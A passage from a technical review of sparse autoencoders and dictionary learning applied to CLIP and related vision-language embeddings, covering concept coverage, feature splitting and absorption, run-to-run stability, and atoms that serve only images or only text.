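Random dictionaries contain the concepts far better than trained ones. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random atoms are more spread out and so span a larger cone. In a direct comparison, random dictionaries covered 51% to 63% of the trained atoms, while trained dictionaries covered 10% to 45% of the random ones.

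Geometry makes the problem worse than it first appears. These SAEs had twice as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions. Wendel's theorem implies that nonnegative combinations of that many random directions cover the entire space with probability one half, provided that each direction is as likely as its opposite. With four times as many directions as dimensions, they almost certainly cover it.

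A cone that fills the space contains every concept and every meaningless direction, so containment can be evidence of meaning only if the dictionary is small or the combinations are very sparse. The random dictionaries still fall short of full coverage because the penalty makes the weights too small.

For the same reason, coverage should rise as a trained dictionary grows. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, coverage was 0.01 when the dictionary had twice as many latents as the embedding had dimensions, and 0.76 when it had eight times as many. The comparison of SAE types is also hard to interpret for this reason. Rocchi and colleagues prefer ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs partly for their coverage on CUB, which was 0.73 for both with ResNet-50, but the random SAE reached 0.65.

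The other measures favour the trained SAEs, most clearly on ImageNet. On CUB, $R^2$ is a poor guide because a linear map with more inputs than pictures can fit the concept scores perfectly. With 8,192 latents on ResNet-50, $R^2$ was 1.00, and even a bottleneck model with random concepts gave 0.71 for a smaller SAE. The top-20 F1 separates trained from random SAEs on both datasets, but it never exceeds 0.17 for trained SAEs, so most of the strongest latents on a picture don't correspond to its strongest named concepts.

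Rocchi and colleagues regard these measures as a partial check, since an SAE may find real structure that is missing from the list of concepts. They recommend about two atoms per dimension, because the atoms in larger dictionaries align less with individual concepts. Klotz and colleagues also favour moderate sizes, and their best results for CLIP mostly came from SAEs with about one latent per dimension or fewer. The MSAE and the SAEs behind Discover-then-Name had at least eight latents per dimension. These were trained on many more images, so the best size for them may be different, but neither Rocchi nor Klotz and their colleagues tested dictionaries of that kind.

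## Latents that split a concept or carry none

An SAE often spreads a concept over several latents, and some of its latents respond to nothing a person can name. Klotz and colleagues found that small groups of latents matched human labels better than single latents did, which would not happen if every concept had its own latent.

Feature splitting divides one concept among several latents. The SAE in Discover-then-Name, for example, had one latent for arch bridges and another for suspension bridges. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stays off in some cases where it should be on, because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. A latent for tennis might respond to courts, nets and players, yet stay off whenever a latent for tennis rackets is on. Absorption is harder to notice, since all the pictures that activate the tennis latent do show tennis.

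### Why the loss favours both

Suppose CLIP represents tennis by the direction t and rackets by the direction r, which are perpendicular and of length 1. A picture of a tennis match without a visible racket has the embedding t, and one with a racket has t + r. Rackets never appear without tennis. Two dictionaries of two atoms each can rebuild both pictures perfectly:

| Atoms | Weights for t | Weights for t + r | Total weight for t + r |
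|---|---|---|---|
| t and r | 1 on t | 1 on t, 1 on r | 2 |
| t and (t + r)/√2 | 1 on t | 1.41 on (t + r)/√2 | 1.41 |

A ReLU SAE pays for the total weight, so it does better with the second dictionary, in which the tennis latent is off for every picture with a racket. A TopK SAE pays nothing for weight, but the second dictionary uses one latent where the first uses two, which leaves room for another latent. (The phrase "black dog" displaced "black" and "dog" in SpLiCE for the same reason.)

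Splitting can also reduce the number of active latents. If every bridge is either an arch bridge or a suspension bridge, two latents can cover all bridges with only one active per picture. Separate latents for "bridge", "arch" and "suspension" would require two active per picture and reconstruct no better. If some bridges were of neither kind, a general "bridge" latent would be worth keeping for those alone, which would be absorption.

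Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular feature directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became the sum of both directions. The true directions were still perpendicular, so the error came from the SAE, not from overlap between the directions.

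Absorption also appeared in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short". A latent for the word "short" supplied the missing information instead. Its atom was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's atom, but the latent was about five times as active. Larger and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

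### Absorption on CLIP embeddings

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, and repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal language model. They linked a general latent to a specific one if the general latent was usually active when the specific one was.

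This procedure drops the pairs in which the general latent usually stays off, so it can't measure how common complete absorption is. Among the remaining pairs, Grandien and colleagues describe a "soft" form, in which both latents are active but a stronger specific latent weakens the general one. Suppose the racket atom is 0.6t + 0.8r. A picture with the embedding t + 0.5r then needs weights of 0.63 on both the racket atom and t. If the racket is twice as prominent, the embedding is t + r and the weights are 1.25 and 0.25. The tennis latent has lost more than half of its strength, although the tennis component of the embedding hasn't changed.

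In a TopK SAE, the strengths of general and specific latents were poorly correlated, as soft absorption would predict, but this can have other causes. For example, Grandien and colleagues mention that a model's confidence may be higher for "egg" than for "chicken egg".

With the nested thresholds of Zaigrajew and colleagues' MSAE, general latents were more consistently active alongside their specific ones. The links also formed several levels, with chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, but soft absorption remained. The trends were much the same for all three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues blame the training of SAEs more than the embeddings.

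### Patches treated as independent

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (October 2026) traces fragmentation to a different assumption. It studies the vectors that a vision transformer computes for each patch, or small square, of an image. Fragmentation appears there as holes, for instance when a latent for ceilings responds to some patches of a ceiling but not others.

The assumption is that neighbouring patches choose their latents independently. An SAE's loss adds up the error and the sparsity penalty patch by patch. Minimising such a loss amounts to finding the most probable codes, if the noise is Gaussian and the codes have the prior probability

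$$p(Z)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_i R(z_i)\Big)=\prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_i)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the code of patch i and R the sparsity penalty. A probability that is a product over patches treats them as independent. Shuffling the patches of a picture would leave the loss unchanged.

Patches in real images aren't independent, because objects and surfaces cover many neighbouring patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image do. The usual loss doesn't account for this dependence, so it doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole ceiling over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

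The argument shows that the loss neither rewards nor penalises fragmentation, but it doesn't show that the loss causes it. If every patch of ceiling contained the same direction, an SAE could use one latent for all of them without information about which patches are neighbours, so something else must split the concept. Mencattini and colleagues point to a trade-off in which, for a given number of active latents, the best reconstruction may come from atoms that mix pieces of several concepts. Absorption could also fragment concepts.

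Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble the neighbours' codes, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small objects. It adds these terms to the loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}}\|s_i-s_j\|^2+\kappa\sum_i\|r_i\|^2-\sum_{\{i,j\}}\|r_i-r_j\|^2\Big]$$

The sums over {i, j} run over pairs of neighbours, and κ is large enough to stop the local terms from becoming negative. Each patch away from the border has 12 neighbours. A smooth latent with strength 1 on all 12 but 0 on the patch itself adds 12 to the first sum, which now penalises such holes. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbours alone and the local part from what the smooth part leaves unexplained.

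On synthetic patches with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. The tests on real images used DINOv2 and ADE20K, a dataset with every pixel labelled by people. For each kind of object or surface, Mencattini and colleagues expressed the best-matching latent's F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's. The table shows the average of these percentages for TopK SAEs, along with the percentage of variance explained.

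| Active latents per patch | Standard: variance | Standard: relative F1 | Spatial: variance | Spatial: relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

At 16 active latents, their main setting, the Spatial-SAE's relative F1 is 7.9 points higher than the standard SAE's, but it explains 18 points less of the variance, a large drop for what they call a modest cost. Much of the gain also disappears when we compare SAEs that reconstruct equally well. A standard SAE with 8 active latents and a Spatial-SAE with 64 both explain 61.1% of the variance, and their relative F1 differs by only three points.

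An ablation better supports the independence argument. Mencattini and colleagues used a simpler encoder that takes only the patch as input, and compared training with and without the neighbour terms. The terms raised relative F1 in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 6.5 points, and lowered explained variance by 5.5 points. Since the encoder had no access to the neighbours, the improvement must come from the changed loss.

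The paper also reports that codes became more alike within labelled regions, but the loss rewards this directly. With a much larger μ, this similarity rose further, but relative F1 fell by 43 points. A language model that was not told which SAE the latents came from rated Spatial-SAE's higher for all four sparsity methods tested. Most of the improvements carried over to COCO images without new tuning.

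None of these experiments used CLIP. The method could be applied to CLIP's patch vectors, which *CFM* (2026), for example, uses to train a dictionary of concepts that have a location in the picture. It does not apply directly to CLIP's final embedding, which is a single vector for the whole picture and so has no neighbours. Sparsity is the more relevant explanation of fragmentation in the dictionaries that SpLiCE, Discover-then-Name and the MSAE use.

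### Information scope

A latent named "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to a patch of fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) use the term "information scope" for the area of an image that affects a latent's activation. They studied it in SAEs trained on patch vectors from the last layer of three CLIP models.

To measure scope, they cut two crops from a picture, the second shifted by one patch across and one patch down. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and part of their surroundings differ. A latent that depends on local content should respond to the same patches in both crops. For each latent, Ro and colleagues took the five pictures that activated it most and calculated the Contextual Dependency Score:

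$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the latent's activation maps on the shared patches, each rescaled to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance activation must move to turn one map into the other. D is the diagonal of the shared area, which for CLIP ViT-B/16 is 13 patches wide, so D is 18.4. If a latent's whole response moves five patches in all five pictures, the score is 5/18.4 = 0.27.

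Most latents had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues divided the latents at a threshold between the peaks, which was 0.14 for ViT-B/16. Latents below the threshold have local scope. They respond to particular objects or visual attributes, and their top pictures usually have something obvious in common. Between 15% and 32% of the latents, depending on the model, are above the threshold and have global scope. These latents respond diffusely and are often harder to name, although some still respond to broadly related pictures.

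The global latents are closely connected to outlier tokens, which are patches with unusually long vectors. Earlier work found that these patches often lie in plain background and hold information about the whole image instead of local detail. In ViT-B/16, the global latents had an average activation of 83 on outliers and 1.7 on other patches. The local latents averaged 10 on outliers and 32 on other patches.

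Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes on the resulting vectors. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and overlap with human labels on ADE20K (mean intersection over union), both as percentages.

| Model | Task | Original | Without global latents | Without local latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
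| ViT-B/16 | ADE20K | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | ADE20K | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | ImageNet | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | ADE20K | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

The local latents clearly matter for labelling regions. They also matter for estimating depth, where removing them increased the error in every model. Their role in classification is less clear. Removing the global latents improved classification slightly each time, but in the largest model, removing the local ones improved it more. The global latents can't be noise, at least in that model, because what remained was enough to classify pictures very well. Ro and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of information are harder for a linear classifier to use when they are mixed.

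The comparison is uneven because there are two to six times as many local latents as global ones, and no control removes an equal number of latents at random. The results show what a new classifier can learn from the patch vectors, but they show little about CLIP's own decisions. CLIP computes its image embedding from a separate class token, so changing the patch vectors after the last layer cannot affect that embedding or a zero-shot prediction.

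The same division appeared in SigLIP2, another CLIP-style model, and in DINOv2 and DeiT3, which were trained without captions. Global latents therefore do not depend on training with text.

### Putting the pieces together

Grouping the latents of a split concept works well if labels are available. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A classifier that used both detected the letter markedly better than one that used either alone. Grouping should also work for the two bridge latents.

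Absorption is more difficult, because the missing cases may be spread over many specific latents. Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed only if every latent in the group for its first letter stayed off, so the group misses every absorbed word by definition. One can add the "short" latent to the group for S, but each further absorbed word may need another latent.

Soft absorption can be undone with arithmetic. In the tennis example, the total contribution in the direction t is

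$$0.25+1.25\times 0.6=1,$$

which is the correct amount. But this sum is the dot product of the reconstruction with t, so one must already know the direction for tennis. A linear probe would find it from labelled pictures without an SAE.

Grandien and colleagues had no labels, so they had to group latents by how often they are active together. This method can't connect an arch bridge latent to a suspension bridge latent if the two are rarely active on the same picture and no general bridge latent exists. It found no groups at all in a matching pursuit SAE trained on CLIP, because that kind of SAE tends not to activate similar latents together.

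### Latents without a name

A latent that nobody can name may be a failure of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues showed with artificial data that an SAE can produce irregular latents from perfectly regular features. Mencattini and colleagues changed only the loss and got latents that matched human labels better, so DINOv2 can't have caused all of the earlier disorder. On CLIP embeddings, Grandien and colleagues tested an SAE with a fixed hierarchy built into its latents, and the pictures that activated each latent were about as mixed as a random selection. The standard TopK SAE did much better on the same embeddings.

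A global latent may also describe something CLIP computes for which people have no word. Outlier tokens exist in CLIP before anyone trains an SAE, and their positions are unstable too. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop by one patch, the attention to outliers in ViT-L/14 moved more than three times as far as the attention to other patches. The SAE also left only 4% of the outliers' variance unexplained, compared with 18% over all patches. Such latents could also explain part of what SpLiCE leaves out, though nobody has shown that they survive in the final embedding.

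Some latents look wrong only because CLIP's categories differ from ours. Grandien and colleagues found a latent in the MSAE that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. It would score poorly on visual similarity, but it makes sense for a model trained on captions, where all of these can be called "pool".

One could decide between the two explanations for a particular latent by training different kinds of SAE on the same CLIP vectors and checking whether the latent reappears. Ro and colleagues used only BatchTopK SAEs with a single sparsity setting, so their global latents have not yet been tested this way.

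## Atoms that respond only to images or only to text

The simplest way to check whether an atom reappears is to train the same SAE again from a different random start. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for four vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The first three are CLIP-style models, while AIMv2 learns by predicting its input piece by piece. The most-used eighth of the atoms came back almost unchanged, but the rest did not. They also found that nearly every atom was active only for images or only for texts, which is odd in a space where matching images and texts should lie close together.

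### Choosing the SAE

Their comparison of five dictionary methods on 600,000 COCO embeddings, in which SAEs came out ahead, measured reconstruction at a given sparsity level. Papadimitriou and colleagues scored it by the share of variance explained. With $a_n$ for embedding n, $\hat a_n$ for its reconstruction and $\mu$ for the average embedding, this share is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_n\|a_n-\hat a_n\|_2^2}{\sum_n\|a_n-\mu\|_2^2}.$$

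They chose BatchTopK for everything that followed, partly because it needed less tuning than most of the alternatives.

Since the embeddings come from both photographs and captions, some of the variance that $R^2$ counts comes from the distance between the two groups. With equal numbers of each and the average similarities measured for SpLiCE (about 0.3 within a modality and zero across), that distance would account for about 18% of the variance. Two atoms, one pointing to each group's centre, could explain that share without describing the content of any picture. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by using some of its atoms for modality.

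### Five runs of the same SAE

To compare two dictionaries D and D′ of c atoms each, one first has to pair up their atoms, because the order of the atoms is arbitrary. Stability is the average dot product under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{P}\;\frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(D^{\top}PD'\big)$$

P reorders the atoms of the second dictionary, and the trace adds up the dot products of the paired atoms. If all atoms have length 1, a score of 1 means the two runs produced the same directions. The energy of atom i is its average weight over the dataset, $\text{Energy}_i=\mathbb{E}[z_i]$, so it is high for atoms that are active often or strongly.

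Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 atoms on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. The average stability was 0.16. When they kept only the 512 highest-energy atoms from each run, stability rose to 0.92. These atoms carried about 99% of the total activation.

A stability of 0.16 is hardly better than chance. Two dictionaries of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would score roughly 0.12, because with so many candidates, every atom has a slightly similar match in the other dictionary.

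The rare atoms match even less well between runs. If the 512 most used atoms match at 0.92, they contribute 0.92 × 512/4,096 = 0.115 to the overall score. The other 3,584 can then average only about 0.05, less than random directions of length 1 would. The SAEs only require atoms to be no longer than 1, so the rare atoms may be short and therefore have small dot products. They may also cluster in a few directions that differ from run to run. In either case, the scores provide no evidence that training leads the rare atoms to the same directions each time.

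### Whether the stable core is enough

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs are reliable tools for interpreting these embeddings, as long as one takes energy into account. This seems right for someone who wants to know what the embeddings mostly consist of, since the high-energy atoms stand for things like "red" or "two women".

The low-energy atoms include specific concepts such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts", which are a reason to want a large dictionary. Someone who wants to find unusual pictures, or to check how CLIP represents a small group of people, will often need the atoms that change from run to run. Energy is also an average over the whole dataset, so a yak atom could have the largest weight in the code of every yak photograph and still have almost no energy.

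The SAE has very little data for learning rare atoms, those outside the core. An average core atom gets about 700 times as much activation as an average rare atom. If each embedding had 20 active atoms of equal strength, an average rare atom would be active on about 33 of the 600,000 embeddings. Many slightly different directions would fit so few examples about equally well.

The core, the part of the dictionary that reliably reappears, has 512 atoms, while SigLIP2's embeddings have at least 768 dimensions. The core is therefore not overcomplete, and its stability is not evidence that the SAE has separated more concepts than the space has dimensions.

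The same problem appears in language models, though in a milder form. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. The latents that appeared in only one run were often interpretable, so a single run misses some meaningful ones. Adding runs helped only gradually. With nine SAEs trained on a smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others.

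An atom that doesn't reappear in another run may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the unstable atoms of different runs spanned similar subspaces. Another run might therefore represent yaks with a different combination of atoms from the same subspace. The information would still be there, but we couldn't rely on a single named atom to find it. The shared subspace also has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so it narrows down a concept's direction only a little.

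Instability is more worrying if it means that the SAE has missed the true directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs* on artificial data with known atoms, and found that agreement between runs was strongly correlated with recovery of the true dictionary (0.90). With 3,072 equally common atoms in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 atoms, the similarity fell to 0.18. Recovery also got worse when some atoms were much rarer than others, as is surely true of concepts in photographs.

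Choi and colleagues blame the SAE's encoder, which must calculate each code in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder. Before every update of the atoms, it searches for the best sparse code for each embedding separately, much as SpLiCE does. It recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On two vision models and two language models, its dictionaries agreed across seeds 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE, a far smaller improvement than on artificial data.

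### Changing the mixture of images and texts

The stable atoms might reflect the training data rather than the model. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. More images produced more image atoms and more texts produced more text atoms, but the atoms with the highest energy stayed much the same.

The evidence for this is a set of two-dimensional maps in which the large dots for high-energy atoms appear in similar places for each mixture. Such maps distort distances, and a stability score between the mixtures would have been more convincing. The test shows that the proportion of photographs to captions matters little for the most used atoms, but all the mixtures came from COCO. The most used atoms might be very different in an SAE trained on medical scans or paintings.

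### Tying atoms to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a remedy for instability before the four-model study appeared. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in the space. An archetypal SAE builds every atom as a weighted average of real data points, so no atom can point in a direction far from the data. Because averaging over millions of points is impractical, Fel and colleagues first group the data into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. If C holds the centres as rows, the dictionary is

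$$D=WC+\Lambda,$$

where the entries of each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1. An atom might be 0.6 times one centre plus 0.4 times another. The term Λ, whose size has a fixed limit, lets atoms move slightly away from these averages. Fel and colleagues call the version with this term a relaxed archetypal SAE.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and reconstructed the data almost equally well ($R^2$ of 89.3% and 89.5%). Fel and colleagues found a similar advantage on other vision models, including SigLIP.

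However, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the stability to initialization. In the archetypal SAE, W starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts as one of the cluster centres. All runs use the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung then gave archetypal SAEs random starts as well, using activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The average cosine distance between closest atoms was about 0.17 for two ordinary TopK SAEs and about 0.35 for two archetypal ones. The archetypal constraint didn't make the runs more similar and may even have slowed their convergence. Any SAE can give repeatable results if its starting point is fixed, but that doesn't show whether its atoms are right.

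They also show that cosine similarity can exaggerate stability. If all the data lie off to one side of the origin, any two atoms close to the data will point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.30, and it fell to zero after centring. The same effect may have raised the 0.92 for SigLIP2 a little, since scaling embeddings to length 1 doesn't centre them. It can't account for most of that score, and those SAEs did start from different seeds.

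Despite this criticism, archetypal atoms may still be better in other ways. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether a single latent could detect each object. On SigLIP, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 96% accuracy and the TopK SAE 83%. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80% if the objects were equally common, so the TopK SAE had learned little. But these dictionaries had only as many atoms as there were objects, so the test is very different from finding thousands of concepts in photographs.

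### Measuring which modality an atom serves

For each atom, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated what share of its average activation came from images:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

In an invented example, an atom for surfboards is tested on 100 photographs and 100 captions. It is active on three photographs, with a weight of 0.4 each, and on one caption, with a weight of 0.3. Its average activation is 0.012 for photographs and 0.003 for captions, so its modality score is 0.012/(0.012 + 0.003) = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that only images activate the atom, and a score of 0 would mean that only texts do.

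In all four models, most atoms had scores close to 0 or 1. Rare atoms make this result look stronger than it is, because an atom active on only three embeddings has a one-in-four chance of an extreme score even if it has no preference for either modality. But the pattern became even clearer when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted the atoms by energy, so rare atoms can't explain it. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) also describes dictionaries that split by modality.

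Because of this split, the codes of a surfing photograph and its caption may share no atoms, even if CLIP places their embeddings close together. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried to match COCO photographs to captions by comparing their codes from an ordinary SAE trained on CLIP embeddings. The correct caption ranked first for only 6.1% of the photographs.

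### Unimodal atoms that barely encode modality

An atom that is active only for photographs might just indicate that the input is a photograph. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each atom as a classifier, projecting all the embeddings onto its direction and measuring how well the resulting numbers separated images from texts. An atom that points along the difference between the modalities would score close to 100%, and one perpendicular to it would score about 50%.

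Many of the most used atoms separated images from texts almost perfectly, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, scored close to chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues infer that these near-chance atoms encode meaning that images and texts share, although each responds only to images or only to texts.

The inference needs a baseline, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. With a modality gap of 0.82 and 512 dimensions, as in CLIP, I would expect a random direction to classify about 65% of embeddings correctly as images or text. A low score shows that an atom doesn't mainly encode modality, but a meaningless atom could also score low. Evidence that these atoms mean anything has to come from the images and captions that activate them.

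Papadimitriou and colleagues use what they call the projection effect to explain how such an atom can still be unimodal. A latent becomes active only if its value is among the largest, so a small difference between images and texts can determine which of them activate it. Suppose a latent's values before the cut-off have the same bell-shaped spread for photographs and captions, but the average for captions is one standard deviation higher. The best threshold on those values would correctly classify only 69% of the embeddings as photographs or captions. But if the latent needs a value three standard deviations above the photographs' average to become active, 2.3% of captions activate it and only 0.13% of photographs do. Assuming it is equally strong for both when active, its modality score is about 0.05.

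The encoder can increase the difference further. The classifier test uses the atom's direction, but activation depends on the encoder's weights, which could include a component that detects text even if the atom has no such component.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that CLIP may represent the same concept by different directions in images and texts. They trained one SAE on images and another on texts, then looked for pairs of latents that were active on matching photographs and captions. For one pair that responded to baseball, the activations had a correlation of 0.67, but the atoms had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

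If the directions really differ by this much, the loss should produce unimodal atoms. A single shared atom halfway between the two directions would leave (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21%, of the squared length unexplained in each modality. Two separate atoms would explain all of it without reducing sparsity, since each embedding needs only one of them.

Some of the distance between the baseball atoms may come from the random seed, though, because two SAEs trained on the same images with different seeds also learn many different atoms. Comparing two such image SAEs in the same way would show how much.

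### Pairs of atoms as bridges

If most atoms serve only one modality, something else must explain why CLIP can match photographs to captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that pairs of atoms do this together. An image atom for surfboards and a text atom for surfing may never be active on the same embedding, but they can point in similar directions and respond to the two halves of the same image–text pair. The bridge score combines both properties:

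$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average is over matching pairs of photographs and captions. The first factor is large if image atom i and text atom j are often active on the same pair, and the second is large if their directions are similar.

An image atom for surfboards had high scores with a group of text atoms for related descriptions. A text atom for "banana" was linked to image atoms that responded to bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. Other links involved actions, such as riding a skateboard, and properties, such as "wooden" or "black and white". These are selected examples, but they show that image-only and text-only atoms can correspond in meaning.

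The score also has a useful property that follows from its definition. Adding up all its entries gives

$$\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i z_i^{\text{image}}d_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j z_j^{\text{text}}d_j\Big)\Big],$$

which is the average dot product between the reconstructed photograph and the reconstructed caption. The bridge scores therefore divide the similarity of matching pairs exactly among the pairs of atoms, as far as the SAE reconstructs the embeddings.

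CLIP has to make matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones, but the bridge score is calculated only from matching pairs. Suppose one atom has a weight of 0.5 on every photograph, another has a weight of 0.5 on every caption, and their cosine similarity is 0.1. Their bridge score is 0.025. Two surfing atoms that are active together on 2% of the matching pairs, with weights of 0.4 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, have a bridge score of 0.0019. The first two atoms score 13 times as high, but they add the same amount to the similarity of every photograph and caption, so they don't help CLIP choose a caption.

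Subtracting the value expected for randomly combined photographs and captions would correct this:

$$B'_{ij}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}z_j^{\text{text}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\Big)(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The two general atoms would then score zero, and the surfing atoms would keep almost all of their score. The corrected scores add up to the average advantage of matching pairs over random ones, so one could use them to measure how much of that advantage comes from pairs of unimodal atoms and how much from the few atoms that respond to both modalities. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole advantage to the atoms that respond to both.

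## Training dictionaries whose atoms serve both images and text

The loss of an ordinary SAE scores each embedding separately, so it does not favour using the same atom for a photograph of surfing and for its caption. Changing the encoder or the loss can produce many more shared atoms, but it is harder to tell whether those atoms describe CLIP better or only reflect that change.

### Choosing atoms from the remainder

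The matching pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks its atoms one at a time instead of computing the whole code in one step. If d is the atom with the largest dot product with the remainder r, it gets the weight d·r, and the new remainder is

$$r_{\text{new}}=r-(d\cdot r)\,d$$

Because d has length 1, $d\cdot r_{\text{new}}=0$, so the next step fits only what d left unexplained. Each step also reduces the squared error by $(d\cdot r)^2$. A user can therefore stop early or use more atoms than in training, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse when k changes.

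Costa and colleagues designed the matching pursuit SAE's encoder for hierarchies in which concepts on different levels have perpendicular directions and concepts on the same level may overlap. On an artificial tree of such concepts, only this SAE preserved both properties.

The same procedure could make atoms less dependent on modality. In an invented example, every photograph contains the direction $m_I$, every caption contains $m_T$, and the direction $s$ represents surfing. These are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. A surfing photograph is $0.8m_I+0.6s$ and its caption is $0.8m_T+0.6s$. The SAE's surfing atom leans slightly towards text, with $d=0.98s+0.2m_T$. Its dot product is 0.59 with the photograph and 0.75 with the caption, so a one-step encoder with a cut-off of 0.7 would activate it only for the caption. Matching pursuit first removes $m_I$ or $m_T$, leaving $0.6s$ in both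 cases, and then gives the surfing atom a weight of 0.59 for each.

Costa and colleagues report that their matching pursuit SAE uncovered structure shared by images and texts in a vision-language model. Dhimoïla and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared several types of SAE on CLIP ViT-B/32. With 20 active atoms, matching pursuit explained 86% of the variance and TopK explained 78%, but shared atoms contributed less to the similarity between paired images and texts with matching pursuit than with any other type they compared.

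Near-duplicate atoms may be part of the reason. The SAE used many atoms for slight variants of "this is a caption". The strongest text-only atoms had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.96 and were never active together, but nearly every caption activated one of them.

### A penalty on matching pairs

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, changed the loss. They trained a TopK SAE on matching pairs. For an image embedding x with code z and a text embedding y with code w, the loss is

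$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a photograph has a weight of 0.5 on one atom and its caption has a weight of 0.5 on another. The sum in the last term is then 1. If both use the same atom, the sum is √0.5, or about 0.71, so sharing an atom lowers the loss.

Training also uses random masking, which switches off a random fifth of the latents for each image-text pair before TopK selects the 32 largest activations. The image and text share the same mask, so if the usual surfing latent is off, both embeddings have to be encoded using the same remaining latents. Masking also gives latents that would otherwise never activate a chance to be trained.

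Their SAE also differs from a standard one by learning separate offsets for images and texts, much as SpLiCE centres the two separately. The standard SAE they describe has a single offset, so some of the improvement might come from the second offset rather than from the penalty.

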